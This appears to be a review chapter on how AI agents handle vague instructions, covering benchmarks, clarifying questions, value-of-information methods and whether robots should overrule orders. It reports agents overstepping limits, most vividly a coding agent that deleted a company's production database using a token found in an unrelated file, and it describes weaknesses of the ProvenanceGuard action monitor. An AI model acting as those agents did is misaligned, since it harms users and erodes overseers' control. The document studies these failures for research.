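It shouldn't take a builder long to find out whether a new speaker is like Pia or like Lisa. Suppose the builder starts out thinking the two are equally likely. The natural guess then has a probability of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 2/3, of being right, so the builder should ask. If the answer matches the natural guess, the probability that the speaker is like Pia rises to 3/4, and the next guess has a probability of about 0.83 of being right, which is high enough to stop asking. If an answer ever fails to match, the speaker is like Lisa, and the builder should ask every time from then on.

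The models did nothing like this. Bila and colleagues ran each model through four sessions of 40 instructions. The table gives averages per session, and the points follow from the published counts.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

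GPT-5.1 had been the best at recognizing that Lisa was unreliable, but it asked only one question in four sessions, and that was to Pia. Gemini asked about nearly every omission, regardless of who was speaking. It built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but finished with fewer points because it lost almost 60 per session by asking Pia questions. Claude did best overall, although it had shown the least awareness of the difference between the speakers.

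A builder that never made construction mistakes would score 240 points by always guessing, 280 by asking about every omission and 340 by asking only Lisa. Gemini's policy is therefore the best one for a builder that can't tell the speakers apart, and telling them apart would add another 60 points. All three models also lost points to errors unrelated to the speakers. Gemini got about one structure in seven wrong even though it asked about almost every omission.

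The human comparison comes from an experiment that Mayn describes, in which 80 people built structures from the same instructions and could type a question if something was unclear. The 40 who asked at least one question did so on 37.1 percent of Lisa's instructions and 27.5 percent of Pia's, a larger difference than any of the models showed. However, they lost no points for asking and never received an answer, so their questions show that they had more doubts about Lisa, but not that they would have used points wisely. Claude asked Lisa one more question per session than it asked Pia, but with only four sessions per model, that difference could also be chance.

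At the end of the confidence experiment, Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the two speakers. All three found Pia easier to follow and said this was because Lisa left out more. In fact, both speakers left out information equally often, but Pia's omissions could be filled in from context. The models identified a problem with Lisa's instructions but did not recognise that their own guesses had failed.

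## Do current AI agents stay within what the person meant?

In the block-building game, a wrong guess lost the builder ten points. AI agents, language models that can run commands and operate other software, now make similar guesses on company servers, where a mistake can delete a database. Often nobody checks the guess first. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 93 percent of its permission requests.

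### One job in thirty-two wordings

Ji and colleagues built a test called UnderSpecBench from 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each job has one correct action. The researchers kept the job and the computer system the same and wrote 32 versions of each command, 2,208 in all, by varying three things:

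- how clearly the command states what the person wants done (four levels)
- how precisely it identifies the object, from a full name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several candidates (four levels)
- whether it places the job on a contained system or on a shared one, where a mistake would spread and couldn't be undone (two levels)

A program then compared the system before and after each run. A safe success means the agent did the right thing to the right object and nothing else. In every other run where it acted, the agent chose a wrong target, went too far (for example, by deleting more than necessary), or both. The table shows how the results changed from the clearest or safest wording to the vaguest or riskiest. The last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted.

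| What varied | Agent acted, % | Safe success, % | Wrong target, % | Went too far, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70.9 → 59.5 | 67.9 → 8.6 | 9.6 → 75.1 | 31.4 → 87.0 |
| Intent | 72.3 → 58.5 | 50.9 → 29.4 | 31.9 → 50.4 | 47.3 → 66.3 |
| Reach of a mistake | 65.5 → 64.0 | 42.4 → 43.0 | 37.3 → 37.6 | 54.9 → 54.3 |

The test's design makes much of the sharp drop in safe success unavoidable. When "the old one" fits several branches and only one counts as correct, an agent that picks one without asking can be right only by luck. The agents' real failing was that they kept acting when the target was unclear. They acted only 11 percentage points less often with the vaguest target than with an exact one, so the share of all runs that ended in a violation rose from about 23 to 54 percent.

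Vague intent did less harm, because an agent can often work out what the person wants when the target is unique. For example, an agent told to deal with one particular expired file can usually guess that the person wants it deleted.

The agents acted only 1.5 points less often when a wrong guess could bring down a shared system. In the example with two keys, the assistant's choice depended on the penalty for each mistake. An agent that reasoned this way would be more hesitant to act on a vague command when a mistake could do widespread damage. The small difference is partly reasonable, since an exact command gives an agent little reason to hesitate however much is at stake, but only two of the 32 versions are exact about both the action and the target.

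The agent committed at least one violation in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which it acted, depending on the model and the software running it. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this as a share of all runs, but that share is 27.0 to 46.3 percent. Neither range is an estimate of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the mix of wordings and switched off the usual requests for permission.

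### Who asks, and about what

The software that runs a model as an agent is called a harness. It sends information to the model and carries out the commands the model proposes. Ji and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in a harness called OpenCode. They also ran the first two in their makers' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex.

DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83 percent of runs and asked a question in fewer than 2 percent. It had the most safe successes, at 36.8 percent of all runs, and the most violations, at 46.3 percent. Claude Haiku acted in just under half of its runs and asked in 38 percent with OpenCode and 45 percent with Claude Code. The harness mattered more for Codex-5.1-mini, which asked in 32 percent of runs with the Codex harness and 11 percent with OpenCode. With OpenCode, it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect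 that the Codex harness makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit way to do it.

Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer, but the increase was less regular as the intent became vaguer. In Claude Code, Haiku asked in 63 percent of runs at the third level of vagueness in intent and 50 percent at the fourth. An agent that finds three matching branches can list them and ask which one the person means, but it has less to ask about when the intent is vague.

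Some stronger models handle unclear targets much better. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations fitted that name. The study varied what the search tool revealed and compared 36 earlier agents with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The table shows how often the agents went ahead across 16 requests of this kind. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so acting was a mistake whenever two records matched.

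| What the search returned | Earlier agents acted, % | Newer models acted, % |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 96–100 |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79 | 93–100 |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3–14 |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 0 |

When the search reported a second record, the newer models always looked it up and then never acted. When nothing indicated a second record, they acted almost every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup gives the same results whether there are one or two records, any agent must act before asking equally often in both cases. This resembles the earlier result that no command can distinguish between two plans that produce the same words. The note was an imprecise remedy because it made the newer models just as reluctant to act when there was only one record.

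When the search counted two records, adding "There is only one" to the request made things worse, raising the rate of acting from 65 to 78 percent among 18 of the earlier agents. A false claim about the record itself, such as that a folder was empty, cut the rate from 67 to 28 percent among 27 of these agents when a count showed otherwise. The agents seem to have checked claims about the record they were handling but trusted claims about records they hadn't opened.

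Overall success rates can hide these differences. *NFTBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks involving digital collectibles. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each succeeded on 194 of 213 tasks, but Opus succeeded on 11 of the 13 tasks that called for a clarifying question, while DeepSeek succeeded on 6.

### Limits the agent never heard

An agent can find the right object and do the job but still break a rule the person cares about. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores these three things separately. Its 48 tasks include summarising a file, finding times for a meeting and setting permissions on a folder. Each task has a full version and six others, in which the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing.

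The study tested five models (GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). Each combination ran every version of every task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. In the table, completion means that the agent produced the required result by the required steps, compliance means that it broke none of the task's rules, and success means both. The last column estimates how often the agents would have succeeded if somebody had answered their questions.

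| Version | Completion, % | Compliance, % | Success, % | Success with answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

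On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0 points.

The second result is weak evidence of disobedience, because Huang and colleagues score compliance against the rules in the full version even when they have removed those rules from what the agent sees. In one task, the agent has to find three times for a customer meeting. The full request forbids it to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the description of one tool warns that it exposes credentials and isn't needed. In the version with missing constraints, the warning is gone, the tool offers "the complete validation packet for this task", and the request encourages the agent to use any validation material that seems useful. An agent that opens the packet is scored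 as failing even though it followed the instructions it was given.

The 4.7 percent shows that an agent can finish a job in a way its owner would object to, with nothing in the result to reveal it. This is to be expected if, as with the rug, a command contains no sign of its unstated limits. The figure doesn't show that agents ignore limits, since they complied 98.7 percent of the time when the request stated them. The version with ambiguous constraints tests judgement somewhat better, because it usually keeps some prohibition, such as one on clearly secret material. But it also makes the forbidden tools sound useful, so the 46.6 percent partly measures how well the researchers disguised them.

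The fall in completion is also hard to interpret because nobody replied to the agents' questions. An agent that sensibly stopped to ask what the person wanted was counted as not finishing.

To estimate how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked something and substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of that task. The estimated success rate rises from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal is missing, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when constraints are missing. These figures imply that agents asked in about 30 percent of runs with a missing goal and about 5 percent of runs with missing constraints. An agent can notice that the goal is missing, but it has no reason to ask about a rule it has never heard of. The estimate assumes that an answer would supply everything missing, and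 it doesn't consider whether each question would be worth the interruption.

A model's success with clear instructions didn't predict its success with unclear ones. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna had the highest success rates with full information but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models when something was unclear. The best harness also depended on the model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate on the unclear versions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's by 8.1.

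### When the limit is easy to guess

A fairer test of whether agents respect unstated limits would leave some clue to those limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with ordinary jobs such as tidying a folder. One folder contains two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of a company's passwords. Someone who asks for a tidy-up almost certainly doesn't want that file deleted, and an agent could tell by opening it. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything in the folder.

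Qu and colleagues ran the same jobs with and without a paragraph that stated what the agent was allowed to touch. In the first set of paired jobs, Claude Code never went beyond those limits when it had the paragraph, but did so 17.1 percent of the time without it. That is far below the 95 percent in Huang and colleagues' version with missing constraints, probably because Qu and colleagues left the evidence in place and didn't invite the agent to overstep. The two tests differ in too many other ways to compare directly.

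The harness again made a big difference across a larger set of 500 jobs. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, went too far in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI did so in 5.4 to 27.7 percent. Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent across harnesses, so its rate in any one of them is weak evidence about the model itself.

Stating a limit does not guarantee that an agent will keep to it when it blocks the task. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) gave agents security tasks that they could complete only by breaking the stated limits. Claude Opus 4.8 kept to the limits more often than Sonnet 4.6, by 35.6 percentage points, although Opus was also the more capable hacker.

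Agents can also do too little. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out, and who asks an agent to make it retry the payment. The shop's records show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, so a simple retry charges customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, but the agent could have found it in the records.

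Liu and colleagues wrote 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements, and the initial request covers at most two of them. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, had success rates 53 to 67 points lower with these requests than with full instructions. The agents often fixed only the case the user had reported and missed the general rule behind it, or never opened the record that had the information they needed. They scored 16 to 34 points higher when told to treat the request as evidence of what the job requires than when told to follow it literally.

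This kind of gap seems to be common. In 100 real exchanges between programmers and agents, 56 percent of first requests left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52 percent from the project itself but would have needed input from the user for the rest.

Avoiding one kind of failure makes the other more likely. An agent that reads widely and adds what the job seems to need will do better on the payment task, but it will also have more chances to delete the password file. The cases differ mostly in what the agent does with its inference, since reading the shop's records harms nobody and a deleted file may be impossible to recover.

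### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes the incident from the founder's point of view. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found mismatched credentials.

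The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. This required an access token, which the agent found in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token for managing web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the database that customers were using, apparently along with its recent backups. PocketOS restored its data from a three-month-old backup. When people arrived to collect rental cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

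In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account and agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database. Abdelwahab adds that Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, while the interface the agent used carried them out at once. Railway kept separate copies for disasters and recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway then extended the delay to the interface the agent had used.

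Ji and colleagues cite the case as an example of an underspecified command, one that didn't enforce the limit to staging. The two first-hand accounts suggest that this was a small part of what happened.

Crane doesn't quote the original command, but it evidently didn't cover mismatched credentials. Commands rarely cover such surprises, and the person presumably wanted the agent to stop and ask. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted one of its standing rules, which forbids destructive or irreversible git commands (git is a program that tracks changes to code) unless the user requests them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally apply, but anyone who understood the reason for the rule would have applied it.

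The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it was wrong about the computer system, not about what Crane wanted, and a reminder to stay within staging might have changed nothing, because it thought it was doing so. (A model's explanation after the event may not describe what actually led to the action, so this is weak evidence.)

The remaining causes had nothing to do with language. The token gave the agent access to everything in the account. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have blocked the deletion, however badly the agent had interpreted its task. If the delay that already applied to deletions on the website had applied here too, there would have been two days to undo it.

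### Tracing an action back to the request

The PocketOS agent took an action nobody had asked for, using a token it hadn't been given for that purpose. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) proposes catching such actions by checking where each action comes from. Provenance analysis is an established method for tracing a result, such as a figure in a database, to its sources. Here, the sources are the user's request, the tool documentation and the record of what the agent has done and seen so far.

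Their system, ProvenanceGuard, steps in before the agent does anything that would change the outside world. It uses a language model to answer three questions:

1. Does this tool serve the task? If the user says "request $30 from Daniel" and the agent is about to send Daniel money, the action fails.
2. Does each detail have a source? An amount of $300 fails if the user said $30. A payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850, because the figure follows from the request. The check skips details that the agent is supposed to make up, such as the text of an email.
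3. Is this the only action that passes the first two tests? If the user says "handle it" about a request for payment, the agent could pay or decline, so it should ask first.

For the third question, the system doesn't show the language model the agent's proposed action, since the model might otherwise just generate reasons to approve it.

She and colleagues tested this with 11 language models on recorded agent runs from two existing collections, one mainly of underspecified commands and the other of office work. They compared ProvenanceGuard with two alternatives, which were asking a model whether the action fits the request and putting all the provenance questions in a single prompt. The table gives averages over the 11 models.

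| | Direct question, % | Single prompt, % | ProvenanceGuard, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs allowed, underspecified commands | 44.3 | 14.7 | 2.1 |
| Bad runs allowed, office work | 32.4 | 20.9 | 18.7 |
| Good runs stopped, underspecified commands | 10.9 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| Successful runs stopped, office work | 31.2 | 36.8 | 13.0 |

The improvement on underspecified commands is very large, and most of it came from simply asking about sources. The false alarm figures in the third row are based on only 34 runs, too few to show whether ProvenanceGuard stops more good actions. ProvenanceGuard helped weaker models more than strong ones. In the office tasks, GPT-5 missed 2.3 percent of bad runs when asked directly and 7.4 percent with ProvenanceGuard. The three-stage check cost about one cent per case with commercial models and took 2.9 seconds with a fast one.

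The third question is stricter than the Bayesian methods. When someone in the maze asked for the red key and there were three, CLIPS used the person's likely plan to choose one. Under the formal rule of She and colleagues, the agent should stop if another key also fits the context, however unlikely it is that the person wants it. In practice, a language model decides which alternatives count, so it may ignore very unlikely ones, but nobody has specified how unlikely an alternative must be for the model to ignore it.

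The PocketOS case also shows a weakness in ProvenanceGuard that She and colleagues acknowledge. To save time and avoid false alarms, ProvenanceGuard takes the agent's own plan as given and checks whether the action fits it. If the PocketOS agent planned to fix the credential mismatch by deleting the volume, then the deletion tool fitted the plan, and the agent had presumably read the volume's identifier somewhere in the system. The deletion might still have failed the third question, because the agent could have fixed the mismatch by asking for the right credentials, but only if the plan described the step as fixing the mismatch rather than deleting the volume.

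The check misses unstated limits for a different reason. It looks for evidence that supports an action, and an unwritten rule gives it no evidence against one. In the meeting task with the missing constraints, the request would support opening the validation packet. ProvenanceGuard wouldn't even examine that step, because opening a packet only reads information.

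## When should an assistant infer, ask or keep to the words?

The strictest check in ProvenanceGuard can stop an agent over an alternative that the person almost certainly doesn't want. Decision theory offers a more selective rule, which compares what a question would save with what it costs:

Ask if: expected loss from acting on the best guess − expected loss after an answer > cost of the question

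Decision theorists call the left-hand side the value of information. The 75 percent threshold in the block-building game came from the same comparison.

### What a question is worth

Suppose an assistant is 90 percent sure which files a person wants it to clear away. Asking interrupts the person, which counts as a loss of 1, but the answer removes the risk of a wrong guess. If a wrong guess would permanently delete something, a loss of 100, acting without asking has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100, or 10. That is more than the loss from asking, so the assistant should ask. If the person could undo the mistake with a loss of only 5, the expected loss from acting is 0.5, so the assistant should act.

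| Cost of a wrong guess | Expected loss at 90% confidence | Better choice | Confidence needed to act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (permanent deletion) | 10 | Ask | More than 99% |
| 5 (reversible slip) | 0.5 | Act | More than 80% |

How confident an assistant should be before acting depends on how much damage a mistake would do. The agents in UnderSpecBench hardly adjusted for this. They acted almost as often when a mistake would spread through a shared system as when it would not.

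The assistant can sometimes reduce the loss from a wrong guess. If it moves the files to a recycle bin, the loss falls from 100 to 5, and the assistant no longer needs to ask. But this works only if the person notices the mistake before the bin is emptied. If they miss one mistake in ten, the average loss from a wrong guess is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100, or 14.5. The expected loss from guessing is then 1.45, so the assistant should ask after all.

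The person can also answer incorrectly. If there are two sets of files and the person names the wrong one 5 percent of the time, the expected loss after asking about a permanent deletion is 5. Asking then reduces the expected loss by 5 instead of 10, which is still well worth the interruption.

A question can be more useful when the assistant is less uncertain. In the example with the red and blue keys, a missing key had a penalty of 4 and an unneeded one a penalty of 1. If the person is equally likely to need both keys or only the red one, the assistant is as uncertain as it can be, and an answer would provide one bit of information. But the answer would reduce the expected penalty by only 0.5, because the assistant can bring both keys without asking and incur a penalty of 1 half the time. If the probability that the person needs both is 1/5, an answer provides only 0.72 bits but reduces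 the expected penalty by 0.8. A question is useless if no possible answer would change what the assistant does, however much it would reveal about the person.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this idea to build a test for agents. It turns each decision into an optimization problem, so a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan. This calculation replaces subjective judgments about whether a question was worth asking.

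### Why CLIPS never plans a question

CLIPS can't speak, but giving it a list of questions wouldn't be enough to make it ask them, because it scores actions as if it will soon know the goal. This common shortcut is called QMDP, and *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) explains that planners of this kind assign no value to gathering information.

To see what goes wrong in the permanent deletion example, suppose the assistant can delete the files, ask, or wait for one turn with a penalty of 0.1.

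| Next action | Expected cost if doubt vanishes by itself | Expected cost if only an answer removes doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Delete on the best guess | 10 | 10 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 1.1 (wait, then ask) |

The shortcut accounts for the risk of deleting now. But it assumes that waiting will bring the same certainty as asking, at a smaller penalty, so the assistant waits. By the next turn it has learned nothing and the calculation is the same, so the assistant waits again. It will learn if the person happens to do something revealing, but it will never choose an action in order to learn.

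Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest planning over beliefs instead. The assistant would work out how each possible answer would change its probabilities and what it would then do, as in the right-hand column. This takes a lot of computation if every answer can lead to further questions, so recent systems look only one question ahead.

### Estimating the value with a language model

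*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's own estimates to decide whether to ask a question. The model lists what the person might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the answers, works out how each would change the probabilities, and calculates how much better its final choice would be on average. It then subtracts a penalty for asking and asks the question with the highest remaining value, or acts if no question's value exceeds its penalty.

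The researchers mixed two guessing games. The agent earned 1 point for identifying the right animal out of 100 and 10 points for identifying the right disease out of 15. The penalty per question was the same in both games, but the agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it. It could do this because the researchers had told it how much each correct answer was worth, information that people rarely include in a short request.

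With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method beat the best of several tuned alternatives at the three lowest penalties for asking a question. At the two highest it lost, scoring 1.38 against 2.28 and then −0.96 against 0, the score an agent would get by never asking. An agent that correctly computes the value of its questions shouldn't do worse by asking them. The method probably lost partly because the model's probabilities were unreliable. Dong and colleagues found them less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

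Zhi-Xuan later worked on REVOIR, a system that lets a CLIPS-like assistant ask questions (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, 2026). A language model proposes a few things the user might mean, scores how well each fits the conversation, and then simulates the user's replies to possible questions. In a test, the assistant had to cook meals for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this task satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions.

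Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared REVOIR with a version that scored questions by how much they would reduce its uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, the two gave answers of similar quality when the assistant's first answer was final, but the second version asked more questions. This fits the example with the keys, since some facts about a person make no difference to the task.

They then let users correct a bad answer after seeing it. In a comparison using a small Llama model, REVOIR then needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. If correcting a guess takes the user no more effort than answering a question, the assistant may as well try its best guess first. That reasoning suits a chatbot's answer, which the user is about to read, better than a database change that nobody will look at for a month.

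Without REVOIR, giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason led it to ask very few questions, so extra reasoning did not replace this calculation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suspect that the model used the extra time to compose a better answer to a question it might have misunderstood.

An assistant that plans only one question ahead may fail to ask for information it needs. To deliver a parcel, for example, it needs both a street and a house number. Either one is useless alone, so the assistant may decide that neither is worth asking for.

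### What agents gain by asking

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much it helps agents with long jobs to have their questions answered. They took complete requests from three existing tests, covering office work, software repair and the use of online tools, and removed one or two pieces of information from each request. Then they ran agents on the incomplete requests to see which omissions mattered. Of the 285 requests they kept, 121 had a gap that made every trial fail, 94 produced mixed results, and 70 had a gap that agents reliably filled.

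Five models attempted the requests with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user, who answered only questions about the missing pieces. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model completed successfully at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Online tools, no questions | Online tools, questions allowed | Software repair, no questions | Software repair, questions allowed |
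|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 78 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 72 | 69 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | 74 | 69 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 71 | 79 | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 65 | 73 | 72 |

With complete requests, the models succeeded on 87 to 100 percent of the online tool tasks, so asking recovered between about two fifths and two thirds of the loss caused by the omissions. The gains on office work were only 4 to 7 points. In software repair, Sonnet asked in 11 percent of runs and gained nothing overall, but it also had the highest score without any answers. An agent that can read the code may find the missing detail there, in which case asking would waste the user's time.

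GPT-5.2 asked the most questions. On the online tool tasks, it gained about 7 percentage points per 100 questions, compared with 15 to 17 for the other models. That doesn't show it asked too much, because the last few questions usually help least and may still be worth the user's time. Pu and colleagues didn't assign a value to that time, so we can't tell from their results how much an agent should ask.

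They did test whether an agent responds to a hint about how much its questions would burden the user. In 300 runs, Sonnet asked 266 questions when the instructions described a user sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It completed 64.9 percent of the steps that counted towards success with the patient user and 56.0 percent with the executive. The first 124 questions had raised the score by 16.7 points, and the other 142 raised it by about 9 more. Sonnet also asked more when the missing information was essential, so it responded to some extent to both the burden of asking and the need for the answer.

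In trials with Gemini 3 Flash, replacing a detail in a request with a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting the detail. Agents often made a confident wrong guess about what the phrase meant, whereas they noticed a missing detail more easily.

### Rewarding questions for what they reveal

Other researchers train a model to ask good questions instead of having it calculate their value each time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model that watches an agent deal with a simulated customer and can step in with a question. They rewarded each question as follows, where the goal is a written description of what the customer wants:

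Reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)] / length of the goal's description

Apart from the division by length, this is the same measure that was used to calculate how much a request for forks and knives revealed about dinner. A question that makes the true goal more probable gets a positive reward and asking nothing gets zero, so the model learns not to ask when an exchange would only add clutter. During training, the simulated customer gave details only in response to specific questions, so that the model couldn't earn rewards by asking customers to tell it everything.

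Subtracting the second term was essential. Deng and colleagues also trained a version rewarded only for how probable the goal was after the answer, which gives a question credit for what the conversation had already made clear. With that version, the agent succeeded less often than with no questions.

The model was trained on retail customers, then tested on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table gives averages over five agents.

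| Who asks the questions | Tasks completed, % | Questions per task | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23.6 | 0 | 24.6 |
| A larger model without this training | 23.0 | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| The trained model | 27.3 | 1.2 | 24.9 |

The gain of 3.7 percentage points is modest, but the trained model asked fewer than half as many questions as the untrained one. There may have been little more to gain. One of the agents completed 15.4 percent of tasks with no questions, 17.8 percent with the trained model's help, and only 18.0 percent when the researchers gave it the customer's full intentions at the start. Nearly all its remaining failures therefore had causes other than not knowing what the customer wanted.

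When Deng and colleagues forced the system to ask more questions, the success rate rose from about 15 percent to over 21 percent, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that long exchanges distract the agent.

The reward ignores how much harm a mistake would do, which is the weakness the keys example showed. It gives a detail about gift wrapping the same score as a detail about which order to cancel if both raise the probability of the goal's description equally. This may hardly matter in a shop, where most mistakes are about equally bad, but the reward for an agent that can delete a database needs to include the damage.

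### When a robot should overrule an order

All these methods help an assistant fill in what a command leaves open. The problem is harder when the command is clear but the assistant has reason to think it is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. The car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

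Milli and colleagues model a person who repeatedly orders a robot to take some action. The person knows what they value but sometimes gives the wrong order, with bad mistakes less likely than small ones. The robot treats each order as evidence about the person's values, then takes the action that seems best given all the evidence so far, even if that means disobeying. They prove that, if its model of the person is correct, this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the person never makes mistakes.

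A simplified, invented example shows where the advantage comes from. Someone always wants the robot to go round the rug, but carelessly orders it across the rug one time in five. An obedient robot takes the right route 80 percent of the time. Another robot, which starts with no idea which route the person prefers, follows the majority of the last five orders, including the current one, and takes the right route 94 percent of the time. It disobeys about 19 percent of orders, and nearly nine in ten of the orders it disobeys are mistakes.

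Now suppose the person never makes a mistake. One day in five the floor beside the rug is wet, and on those days they want the robot to cross the rug. The robot has no concept of a wet floor. It receives the same mixture of orders as before and overrules the same 19 percent of them, but now it is wrong every time it disobeys. It does the right thing 81 percent of the time, while the obedient robot is right every time.

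The robot can't tell from the orders alone which of these situations it is in. Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. A robot whose model left out some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. So designers who aren't sure whether people care about wet floors should include them in the robot's model.

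The robot can also check whether its model of the person's values is missing something. Under one common way of estimating values from orders, a robot that has seen only one order should nearly always agree with it, because some set of values usually makes that order the best one. If the robot often finds that no values it can represent would justify an order, its model is probably incomplete. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders while it made this check, and keep obeying if its model failed. This robot did better than the original robot when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

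"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience". In its theorems and simulations, every order names one exact action, so the evidence bears more on overruling a command than on interpreting one.

### Six things an assistant could aim at

Whether an assistant should depart from the words also depends on what it is trying to serve. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible aims and finds a difficulty with each. The middle column of the table uses the example of someone who says "Get me a coffee" late in the evening.

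| Aim | What the assistant might bring | A difficulty Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Any coffee, perhaps a bag of beans | Literal readings can defeat the purpose |
| Expressed intentions | A hot cup of coffee | People can intend things that are mistaken or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Coffee with two sugars, which they always have | People often choose what is bad for them |
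| Informed preferences | Decaf, because they have forgotten their early flight | The assistant has to correct the choices it observes |
| Interests | A glass of water, so that they sleep | What is best for one person may wrong somebody else |
| Values | Coffee, but not from their flatmate's last packet | People disagree about which values should count |

Gabriel favours the last aim, in the form of principles that let people direct the assistant within limits. CLIPS aims at intentions, and Milli and colleagues' robot at preferences. As an assistant moves from instructions towards interests, it gives the person's words less weight and relies more on its own view of the person, so the arguments for keeping to the words become stronger.

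One argument for keeping to the words is that literal obedience is predictable. People can plan around a tool that does exactly what they say, and they can tell when it has gone wrong. An assistant that acts on what it infers they want may surprise them, and they may not know which inference to correct.

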